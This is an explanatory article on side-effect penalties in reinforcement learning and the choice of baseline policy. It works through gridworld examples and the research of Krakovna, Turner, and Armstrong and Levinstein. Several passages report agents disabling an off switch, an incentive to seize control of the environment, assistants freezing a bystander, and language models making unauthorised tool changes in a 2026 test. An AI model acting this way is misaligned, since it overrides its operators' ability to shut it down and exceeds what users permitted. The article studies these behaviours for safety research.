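# Baseline policies for judging what an AI agent causes, and the problem of choosing a default such as doing nothing

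## Agents, policies and side effects

In AI safety research, a baseline policy is a default course of action, often doing nothing. Researchers compare its results with the results of what an agent actually does. If a cleaning robot leaves behind a broken lamp that would still be whole had the robot stood still, then the robot broke the lamp. Designers use these comparisons to penalize an agent for the changes it causes, hoping it will do its job without damaging things nobody told it to protect. A poor default makes the comparison unreliable, and for some agents, such as one already steering a car along a motorway, it is hard to identify a harmless default.

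Most work on baselines comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The field's standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor.

### A robot, a vase and six squares

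A robot is in a room of six squares, three across and two deep. It starts in the top left corner, A, and has to get to the top right corner, B. A vase stands in the square between them and breaks if the robot enters that square.

A state is everything that matters about the room at one moment, which here means where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. There are eleven states, because the robot can be in any of the six squares if the vase is broken, but only in the five squares without the vase if it is whole.

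The actions are up, down, left, right and a no-op, which leaves the robot where it is. For each state and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. Earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities, which is what "Markov" in the name refers to. In this room every probability is 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, "right" might move the robot with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1.

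The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step it begins outside B and 0 for each step it begins in B, so a quicker route to B earns more total reward. Later rewards count for less because a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In this example, $\gamma$ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it. Walking straight through the vase takes two steps and has the value −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Going around takes four steps and has the value −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44. Walking through the vase has the higher value, so a robot that learns this task perfectly breaks it.

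Much of the later argument depends on the no-op action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) likewise assumes that the agent has an action that does nothing. This is a minor assumption for a robot on a grid.

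### What the reward leaves out

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or gouge the wall, and no designer will think of everything. Amodei and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective, which covers one aspect of a large environment and so implicitly gives the others no value. An agent that optimises such an objective will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain, such as the two steps saved in the six-square room.

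A side effect is a change to the world that the agent causes and that its task did not require. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right because they build the agent for that task. They more often make mistakes in the environment part, since it has to cover every undesired outcome beyond the task. A related difficulty in older, logic-based AI is the frame problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes as the challenge of representing what an action changes without also writing out the many obvious things it does not change.

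*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, dismisses explicit lists of safety constraints as laborious and brittle, and looks for a general heuristic against side effects instead. A rule against every irreversible change would be general enough, but it would forbid too much. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent making an omelette. It has to break eggs, which is irreversible, so a hard rule that the starting state must always remain reachable would rule out the omelette however large the reward for it. The designer wants an agent that will break the eggs but avoid breaking a vase along the way.

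Amodei and colleagues argue that an agent's side effects will be negative on average, because they push the world away from a status quo that may already reflect what people want. That seems right for a furnished room. But the claim is about averages, and Lindner and colleagues point out that some unrequested effects are neutral or even welcome.

Real AI agents also have this problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 harmless office tasks with email, calendar and ticket tools. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer's email. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%. Much of this comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the test counts any change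 made before a clarifying question as a violation. Without those tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs still contained an unauthorised change. The test measures breaches of permission, not harm, and it needed no baseline because its designers listed exactly which changes the user had allowed for each task. Writing such lists is feasible for 201 constructed tasks, but a general penalty for side effects should save designers that work.

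### A price on impact

Such a penalty leaves the task reward alone and deducts something for impact. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward at time $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The baseline state $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the default would have led to by the same time. The deviation measure $d$ gives the difference between the two states as a number, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that number relative to the task reward. Lindner and colleagues find that most proposals in the literature fit this form.

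The designer can choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately, and a bad choice of each can cause different problems. A bad baseline can give the agent a reason to interfere with events that would have happened anyway, or to undo its own useful work. For now, the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had stood still on the step in question.

For the deviation measure, a plain distance between states is a poor start. Amodei and colleagues observe that the way the designer represents the state could decide whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing. Counting what the agent can still bring about is sturdier. The crudest version asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, and its defect is that every irreversible act receives the same maximum score, whether the agent breaks one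 vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, the average loss in the states that the agent can still reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $|S|$ is the number of states. $R(x; y)$ measures how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$. In the simplest version, for a world without chance, it is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ in any number of steps and 0 otherwise. A discounted version gives lower scores to states that take longer to reach, so it also registers changes that the agent could reverse with some effort.

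In the six-square room, the robot can reach all eleven states while the vase is whole. Once the vase breaks, the robot can never again reach the five states with a whole vase, so the simple version gives a deviation of 5/11, or about 0.45. Every step of the detour scores 0, because the robot can always walk back.

Multiplying the deviation by a weight $\beta$ gives a penalty of $\beta$ × 5/11 for breaking the vase. The robot receives this penalty only once, on the step when the vase breaks, because on the next step the vase would be in pieces even if the robot stood still. For comparison, the omelette task, with made-up numbers, has a reward of 50 when the eggs break and a deviation of 0.5, because breaking them makes half the kitchen's states unreachable. Leaving the eggs alone brings no reward or penalty.

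| Weight β | Through the vase | Around the vase | Make the omelette | Leave the eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.81 | −3.44 | 49 | 0 |
| 10 | −6.45 | −3.44 | 45 | 0 |
| 200 | −92.81 | −3.44 | −50 | 0 |

At a weight of 10, the robot avoids the vase and makes the omelette, as the designer hoped. The penalty of about 4.5 for breaking the vase exceeds the 1.54 gained by taking the short cut, and the penalty of 5 for breaking the eggs is far below the reward of 50 for the omelette. Any weight between about 3.4 and 100 works. At a lower weight, such as 2, the robot walks through the vase, and at a higher one, such as 200, it doesn't make the omelette.

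The eggs have a larger deviation than the vase. The penalty doesn't distinguish the intended effect on the eggs from the accidental effect on the vase; only the size of the task reward separates them. If the designer valued speed more and subtracted 10 from the reward for each step instead of 1, the short cut would be worth about 15.4, and at a penalty weight of 10 the agent would again break the vase.

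To choose the weight for their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. That measure already counted the side effect as a failure, so a designer who does not know which side effects to expect has no equivalent. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight until the agent starts to do useful work, which at least errs on the side of caution. Seven years later, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still lists the lack of a principled way to set the weight as a limitation of its method.

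### Losses, gains and the off switch

That method, attainable utility preservation, rests on the second deviation measure that recurs in this literature. Turner and colleagues reasoned that an accident which matters tends to matter for many purposes at once: spilled paint is bad for every goal that involves a clean floor. So one can take a collection of other goals, each with its own reward function, and ask how much the agent's action changes what it could achieve on each. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, slightly adapted, attainable utility is

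$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \big|V_g(s'_t) - V_g(s_t)\big|$$

where $G$ is the collection of other goals and $V_g(s)$ is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect on goal $g$ from state $s$ onwards. Suppose that there are four such goals, each worth 10 to an agent that pursues it well, and that one of them is to keep flowers in the vase. Breaking the vase takes that value from 10 to 0. If the other three stay as they were, the deviation is 10/4 = 2.5.

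The goals need not include the one the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and report that as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in gridworlds not much bigger than the room above. Attainable utility also takes less computation than relative reachability, which in its exact form needs the reachability of every state from every state, or 121 pairs for eleven states. Krakovna and colleagues concede that this is intractable for anything much more complex than a gridworld.

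The two formulas also differ in how they treat gains. Relative reachability uses the truncated difference, $\max(\cdot, 0)$, so it penalizes only losses, while attainable utility uses the absolute difference, $|\cdot|$, so it penalizes gains as well. Suppose the robot picks up a key that raises the value of one of the four goals from 0 to 10. The absolute difference gives a penalty of 2.5, the same as for the vase, and the truncated difference gives none. Either measure can use either difference without changing the rest of its formula.

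Turner and colleagues use a shutdown example to defend penalizing an agent for becoming more capable, which looks perverse, particularly if the new capability would be useful to the people it works for. Suppose that the agent's operators are about to switch it off, and that they will succeed if it does nothing. Since it can't achieve anything once it is off, disabling the switch improves its prospects on almost every goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, whereas a penalty on every change would be large.

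They built a small grid to test the point, in which the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off switch within the first two steps. An agent that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone under the absolute difference but disabled it under the truncated difference. The absolute difference was not enough by itself. A version that used it but learned without planning, and compared acting with not acting only one step ahead, also disabled the switch, because the shutdown came too late to show up in the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues found the same split between truncated and absolute differences when the baseline was an agent that had done nothing since the start. These toy experiments from 2019 show which behaviour each formula rewards, but they are not evidence of how a present-day system treats its off switch.

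Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalizing the absolute difference can deter the agent from desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does. Not all later work uses the absolute difference. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) averages only the negative changes in value, on the grounds that only harmful effects deserve punishment. According to Turner and colleagues' argument, a penalty of this kind does not discourage an agent from keeping itself switched on.

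## Why a baseline is needed

Nothing in the six-square room moves unless the robot moves it, so a designer could compare each state with the starting state. This is the starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$ for every $t$. The detour would still incur no penalty, and breaking the vase would still incur one, though on every later step instead of only once. This baseline requires no simulation of what would have happened otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that earlier methods for safe exploration relied on it when they rewarded an agent for being able to return to where it began.

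Most environments change even when the agent does nothing. The hands of a clock move, as Turner and colleagues point out, so an agent penalized for every difference from the starting state is penalized for that movement too, although it never touched the clock. It could avoid the penalty by stopping the clock. This is interference, which means departing from the default for a purpose other than the task. The starting-state baseline creates an incentive to interfere because it doesn't distinguish the changes that would have happened without the agent.

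### The sushi restaurant

Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry human eats it at the end of the belt. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which is unrelated to the sushi. It can go left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or it can step into the dish's square and knock it off the belt, which stops the human from eating the sushi. Both routes take the same number of steps.

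Suppose the agent is penalized for lost reachability, measured against the starting state, in which the dish is on the belt. Once the human has eaten the dish, the agent can never again reach a state that contains it, so the agent is penalized just as it was for the broken vase. The agent isn't causing this loss, so it can prevent the loss only by taking the food away, not by being careful.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in this world with every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures. The baselines were the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start (initial inaction), and the state that would exist if it had done nothing instead of its last action (stepwise inaction). The deviation measures were relative reachability, attainable utility, and plain unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to get back to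 the baseline state. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, and each result is an average over 20 training runs.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |
| Relative reachability | takes the sushi | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |
| Attainable utility | takes the sushi | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |

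Both inaction baselines solve the problem because the human eats the sushi if the agent stands still, so a state without the sushi no longer counts as a deviation.

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 even at the best penalty weight the researchers tried, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. A badly chosen weight therefore does not explain the failures in the first column. The two routes are equally long, so even a small penalty can determine which one the agent takes. An agent with no penalty had no reason to prefer either route and left the sushi alone most of the time. It scored 0.8, so the penalty meant to make the agent safer made its behaviour worse.

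Unlike the other measures, unreachability with the starting-state baseline gives the agent no reason to touch the sushi. Once the belt has moved the dish, the agent can't restore the original arrangement, even by knocking the dish off, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 at every step whatever the agent does. This is unexpected because unreachability measures only the agent's ability to get back to the start, and so would be expected to encourage interference the most. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work on DeepMind's safety research blog, describes the measure as avoiding interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". Victoria Krakovna called the result an artefact of the gridworld in an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP.

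### The same failure with other measures

The toy restaurant may be weak evidence by itself, but Turner and colleagues tested interference in a different gridworld, where a pallet moves towards a human and the agent can block its way. They compared seven agents, including three versions of attainable utility preservation that differed only in the baseline. Only the version with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. The versions with the two inaction baselines went to the goal without interfering, as did an ordinary agent with no penalty.

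In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried a starting-state penalty in a larger and much busier world. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns of living cells, and its task doesn't involve the other patterns nearby. Some levels contain "spawners", cells that keep producing new life at random.

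The penalty subtracted a fixed amount from the agent's reward for every cell that differed from its starting value, and restored that amount if the agent returned the cell to that value. Wainwright and Eckersley chose it partly because the agent could calculate it without a simulator, and they expected it to do badly where things change by themselves. On still levels, a moderate penalty gave a reasonable trade-off between performance and safety, although safety remained poor. On levels with spawners, which create new patterns, penalties accumulated soon after the start whatever the agent did, and they seemed so random that they obscured the reward for the task. In a region that contained only spawners, an agent would destroy them rather than let them create patterns. The penalty increased the damage to these changing patterns because removing new growth brought the board closer to its starting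 state.

This penalty counts cells and does not depend on reachability or the value of other goals. Interference appears with three very different deviation measures, which suggests that the baseline causes it.

### Rewarding future options

A designer might try to avoid choosing a baseline by rewarding the agent for keeping its options open, without comparing the current state with anything. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts with this idea and derives it from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people will later want the agent to do other things in the same surroundings. A broken vase matters because a later task might be to put flowers in it.

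In their method, the current task is followed by one unknown future task, which begins in whatever state the agent has left behind. Each possible future task $i$ consists of reaching one particular goal state. The agent receives an auxiliary reward, on top of its task reward, for how well placed it is to carry out these tasks:

$$r_{aux}(s_t) = \beta \, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s_t)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and it is the same for every goal state. $V_i(s_t)$ is $\gamma^n$ if the quickest route from $s_t$ to the goal takes $n$ steps, and 0 if no route exists. If the world involves chance, $V_i(s_t)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^n$. $\beta$ is a weight, as before. $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s_t$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because the discount factor $\gamma$ is treated as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

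The older idea of rewarding reversibility is a special case of rewarding an agent for being able to complete future tasks, in which the only future task is to return to the starting state. Spreading the probability over many goals makes the reward depend on the size of an irreversible change, as relative reachability also does.

The formula lowers the agent's reward when an option disappears, regardless of who or what removed it. When a human eats a sandwich, every future task that involves the sandwich becomes impossible, and the agent's reward falls as much as if the agent had thrown it away. The agent therefore gains by taking the sandwich first. People close off options all the time by using things up or giving them away, and a capable agent with this reward would have reason to stop them. Krakovna added a warning to her AXRP interview that such an agent may have an incentive to take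 control of its environment, to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options.

### Defining an interference incentive

The sushi restaurant shows what interference looks like, but a general definition has to separate the incentive created by the auxiliary reward from the incentive created by the task. An agent that crosses a room also departs from doing nothing, and it should. Krakovna and colleagues separate the two by removing the task. They take the original decision process and set its task reward to 0 in every state, leaving the states, actions and transitions as they were. In this no-reward process, the agent receives only the auxiliary reward. The value of a policy $\pi$ there is

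$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_{aux}(s_t)\right]$$

where the states are those that the agent passes through when it follows $\pi$ from $s_0$. Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy. An interference incentive exists if there is some policy $\pi_{int}$ for which

$$W_{\pi_{int}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the default. If another policy earns more reward than the default, the auxiliary reward itself gives the agent an incentive to depart.

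Their smallest example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The agent starts in $x_0$, where action $a$ leads to $x_1$ and action $b$ keeps the agent in $x_0$. No action leads from $x_1$ back to $x_0$. The default policy always chooses $a$. For example, $x_0$ could be a dish on the table and $x_1$ an empty table, where $a$ lets somebody eat and $b$ holds the dish out of reach.

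Take a discount factor of 0.9, a weight $\beta$ of 1, and two equally likely future tasks, one with the goal $x_0$ and the other with the goal $x_1$. From $x_0$, the agent has already reached the first goal and can reach the second in one step, so the two values are 1 and 0.9. From $x_1$, the first goal is out of reach and the agent has already reached the second, so the values are 0 and 1. With the factor $1-\gamma = 0.1$, the auxiliary rewards are

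$$r_{aux}(x_0) = 0.1\,(0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9) = 0.095$$

$$r_{aux}(x_1) = 0.1\,(0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 1) = 0.05$$

Both policies receive 0.095 at the start. After that, the default stays in $x_1$ and the blocking policy stays in $x_0$. The discounts for these later steps, $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots$, add up to 9, so the default receives another 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 and blocking receives another 9 × 0.095 = 0.855. Blocking has the higher $W$, so there is an interference incentive.

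The incentive doesn't require the two tasks to be equally likely. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by blocking whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities of the tasks with the goals $x_0$ and $x_1$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the incentive disappears only if the task with the empty table is at least ten times as likely as the task with the dish. The condition is lopsided because both goals can still be reached from $x_0$, one of them a single step later, while $x_1$ rules out one goal for good.

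A reward for reversibility also creates an interference incentive if the agent can preserve the starting state. This effect is not visible in the sushi restaurant, but it appears in this example when all the probability goes to the starting state, so that $F(0) = 1$ and $F(1) = 0$. The default then earns nothing after the first step, while blocking earns 0.9.

### Adding a reference agent

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues reintroduce the default as a filter on the future tasks. At each step $t$, the method computes the state $s'_t$ that the default would have led to by then. It then considers two hypothetical agents heading for the goal of a future task, one starting from the actual state $s_t$ and a reference agent starting from $s'_t$. The reward for the future task arrives only once both are at the goal, so whichever gets there first has to wait for the other.

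If the actual agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the reward arrives after the larger of the two numbers. Without chance in the world, the value of the future task is therefore

$$V_i(s_t, s'_t) = \gamma^{\max(n, n')} = \min\big(V_i(s_t),\, V_i(s'_t)\big)$$

so the agent gets credit for a future task only up to what the reference agent could achieve. A task that needs the sushi is worth nothing, because the reference agent let the human eat it and can never complete the task. Saving the dish no longer brings any reward. Breaking a vase still costs the agent something, because the reference agent's vase is whole and the actual agent's is not.

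In the two-state example, the reference agent is in $x_1$ from the first step and can't get back to $x_0$, so the task with the goal $x_0$ doesn't count for either policy. On the remaining task, an agent that followed the default is already at the goal, while an agent that blocked the change is one step away.

| | Following the default | Blocking the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per later step, no filter | 0.05 | 0.095 |
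| Discounted total after the first step, no filter | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| Reward per later step, with the filter | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Discounted total after the first step, with the filter | 0.45 | 0.405 |

Blocking now earns less than leaving things alone, because the filter removed the credit for an option that would have disappeared anyway. The default earns the same as before.

The general proof uses the same step. Since the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them, for any policy $\pi$

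$$W_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\beta \sum_i F(i) \min\big(V_i(s_t), V_i(s'_t)\big) \le \sum_{t} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s'_t)$$

The right-hand side equals the reward from following the default. An agent that follows the default is always in the same state as the reference agent, so the two values inside the minimum are equal and the filter removes nothing. No policy can do better than the default, so there is no interference incentive. The argument covers deterministic worlds, where following the same policy from the same start always leads to the same states. In a world with chance, the agent and the reference agent could both follow the default and still end up in different states.

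The filtered reward is closely related to relative reachability. The truncated difference from the previous section, applied to one goal state, is $\max(V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t), 0)$, which equals $V_i(s'_t) - \min(V_i(s_t), V_i(s'_t))$. The agent can't influence $V_i(s'_t)$, so maximizing the filtered reward is equivalent to minimizing the penalty. Krakovna told AXRP that she found this reassuring, because relative reachability had started as a formula that seemed intuitively right, and now much the same formula followed from an assumption about future tasks and a condition against interference.

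### The 2020 experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in a new version of the sushi restaurant, in which the agent has to take a longer path to interfere. This is a better test than the 2018 version because an agent that takes the sushi now loses time by doing so. They also used worlds where only the agent changes anything. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, a box blocks the way, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it.

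The researchers trained two kinds of agent. One calculated the values of the future tasks exactly, which is feasible only in very small worlds. The other estimated them with a neural network that takes the current state and a goal state as input. Both learned the outcome of doing nothing from their own experience of the no-op action. For each agent, the researchers chose the largest weight $\beta$ on the auxiliary reward that still let the agent complete its task (or, for the network, earn at least 90% of the task reward).

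| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interferences per episode | Vase: side effects per episode | Box: side effects per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

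The figures are averages over the last 1,000 episodes of training, in 10 runs for the exact agents and 50 for the network. The exact agent took the sushi every time without a baseline and never with one. The network was less reliable, but adding the baseline still reduced its interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The baseline made no difference to the side effects in the other two worlds, so at least here, the agent did not cause more damage of its own when it stopped interfering with the human.

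With the reversibility reward, the agent again leaves the sushi alone. It can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the reward is always 0 and gives it no reason to interfere. In the box world, the same insensitivity means the reward fails to discourage a side effect. Once the agent has pushed the box in any direction, it ends up on the other side and can't restore the original arrangement. It loses the whole reward whichever way it pushes, so it takes the short route, which jams the box in the corner.

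Like the shutdown experiments, these small demonstrations from 2018 to 2020 show what each formula rewards, not how present-day systems behave.

### What the definition leaves open

The condition applies to an agent that has no task, and it specifies only which policy should score highest. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that it doesn't rank the other policies. Their ranking matters once the task reward is restored, because the agent then leaves the default and follows one of them. Two routes to the goal may differ only in whether the sushi ends up on the floor, and the condition doesn't determine which should score higher. Krakovna agreed, and described the definition as the best precise version she had found rather than the final answer.

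The definition covers only departures from the default that the auxiliary reward encourages, not those that the task encourages. Depending on the task, an agent with no interference incentive can therefore still interfere a great deal. For example, an agent may do better at its task if its operators never switch it off. The filtered reward gives the agent no extra reason to disable the switch, but it probably gives it little reason not to. In a deterministic world, the filtered reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a truncated difference, and an agent with that combination disabled the switch in the shutdown experiments.

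Some measures of an agent's options remain flawed even with a baseline. Empowerment, a common one, is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, or roughly how much the agent's choices affect what happens next. An agent that maximizes empowerment has an incentive to interfere. Penalizing only a loss of empowerment relative to the default can still miss damage because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, the total can stay the same while the options that make it up change. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi, it loses the options that involve the vase and gains those that involve the sushi. Its empowerment might not change, and then it would not be penalized for breaking the vase. Relative reachability compares states one by one, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in another.

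### When the options belong to somebody else

More recent work applies the comparison to agents that look after another person's options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in five-by-five gridworlds that contain a user, whom the assistant is there to help, and a bystander. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment. Others inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. Neither objective mentioned the bystander, and the researchers measured what happened to the bystander's empowerment as a result:

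$$D_B(\pi, \pi_{ref}) = J_B(\pi_{ref}) - J_B(\pi)$$

$J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's discounted total empowerment over an episode in which the assistant follows the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the policy of a reference assistant in the same world. If $J_B(\pi_{ref}) - J_B(\pi)$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. The formula needs a reference policy for the same reason the sushi agent does. A bystander may have few options because of walls that the assistant didn't build.

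Across 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of cases, depending on capability. Assistants that pursued an inferred goal did so in 49% to 96% of cases. The highest rate came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. In the runs the researchers inspected, such an assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the way of the user's goal. The assistant interfered with another person's actions in the everyday sense, but the 2020 definition would not count this as interference because it served the task.

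The percentages also depend on the reference policy, which in these experiments was an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box there because freeing the bystander never helps the user, and the researchers count this as disempowerment by omission. It counts as a loss only because a random assistant will sometimes move the box by accident. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would count as no loss, since the bystander would stay trapped under that policy too.

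## Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline of an AI that is never switched on

A reference assistant that acts at random or does nothing is still present with the user and the bystander. An older proposal, in Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), instead compares the world in which an AI runs with a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning it on. The inaction baselines of the previous section are later, simplified versions of this switch-off baseline.

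Armstrong and Levinstein were concerned with what a very powerful AI might do with an ordinary goal. An instruction to filter spam, for instance, is compatible with shutting down the internet. A list of everything the AI must leave alone would have to grow with the AI's power, so they propose a general penalty instead:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ is a weight, like $\beta$ in the earlier formulas. The utility $u$ has a maximum, which the AI should be able to get close to without much difficulty. Suppose $u$ rises from 0 to 1 as the AI makes its first 100 paperclips and then stays at 1. At a weight of 10, any plan with an impact above 0.1 is worse than making no paperclips and having no impact. If $u$ kept rising with every paperclip, the utility of a trillion paperclips could outweigh a very large penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein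 intend $R$ to have no upper limit, but the first measure they propose for it can't exceed 1. With that measure, only the limit on $u$ stops the AI from accepting a huge impact in exchange for more paperclips.

Armstrong and Levinstein are also less hopeful than Turner and colleagues about finding the weight by lowering it until the AI becomes useful. A designer might try a million settings at which the AI does nothing, then find that the next reduction makes it dangerous.

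### A wire through an unstable gas

To define $R$, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the designers start the AI by sending a signal along a wire. The signal passes through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off.

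The impact of the AI is the difference between what is likely given $X$ and what is likely given $\neg X$. For a single description $D$ of the world, such as "the price of steel doubles this year", the difference is

$$|P(D \mid X) - P(D \mid \neg X)|$$

One of their measures is the largest such difference across a vast collection of coarse descriptions of the world. The descriptions have to be coarse because a world with the AI running always differs in some detail from a world with the AI off.

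Suppose the price of steel has a 5% chance of doubling if the AI is off. An AI that orders enough wire for 100 paperclips leaves that chance at 5%, so its impact by this measure is 0. An AI that tries to turn all the steel it can get into paperclips raises the chance to nearly 100%, so its impact is about 0.95. If impact is given a weight of 10, the penalty is 9.5 for a task worth at most 1.

The gas is there because a conditional probability is a ratio:

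$$P(D \mid \neg X) = \frac{P(D \text{ and } \neg X)}{P(\neg X)}$$

If the signal were certain to arrive, the denominator would be 0 and there would be nothing to compare the AI with. $X$ must therefore have a probability below 1, but it can be as close to 1 as the designers like. If the gas blocks one signal in a million and the price doubles in 5% of those cases, the ratio is 0.00000005 divided by 0.000001, or 0.05. It would still be 0.05 if the gas blocked half of all signals. This lets the designers, who presumably want to use the AI, make it almost certain to start.

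Once the AI is running, nobody can observe what happens given $\neg X$. Both probabilities are the AI's own estimates, which Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known problem. An AI that can modify itself might change the part that makes the estimates, and so change $R$. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too.

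### Evidence and effects

$P(D \mid \neg X)$ is the probability of $D$ once we learn that the signal failed. It can differ from the probability that $D$ would have had if somebody had stopped the signal and changed nothing else, because whatever blocks the signal may have other effects.

For example, suppose that the wire runs outdoors and that storms can interrupt it. There is a 1% chance of a storm, which always causes a power cut in the town, and power cuts have no other cause. The signal fails half the time in a storm and once in 10,000 times otherwise. A failed signal is then strong evidence of a storm:

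$$P(\text{power cut} \mid \neg X) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.98$$

If the signal arrives, the probability of a power cut is only about 0.005, as long as the AI leaves the power supply alone. The measured impact is therefore about 0.98, even though the AI does not affect the weather. An AI that could cut off the town's power would reduce the measured impact by doing so.

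A causal counterfactual avoids the problem because it changes the signal but not the weather, so the probability of a power cut is 1% whether or not the AI starts. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that such a counterfactual may be better for someone interested in the effects of $X$ and not in what $X$ is evidence for, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. The choice matters less with their gas, provided that whatever disturbs the gas disturbs nothing else important.

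*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes causal and conditional counterfactuals from two other kinds, one based on the closest possible world and the other on the closest model. A designer who asks only for "the world in which the AI is off" still has to choose among these four.

### What people do when the AI fails to start

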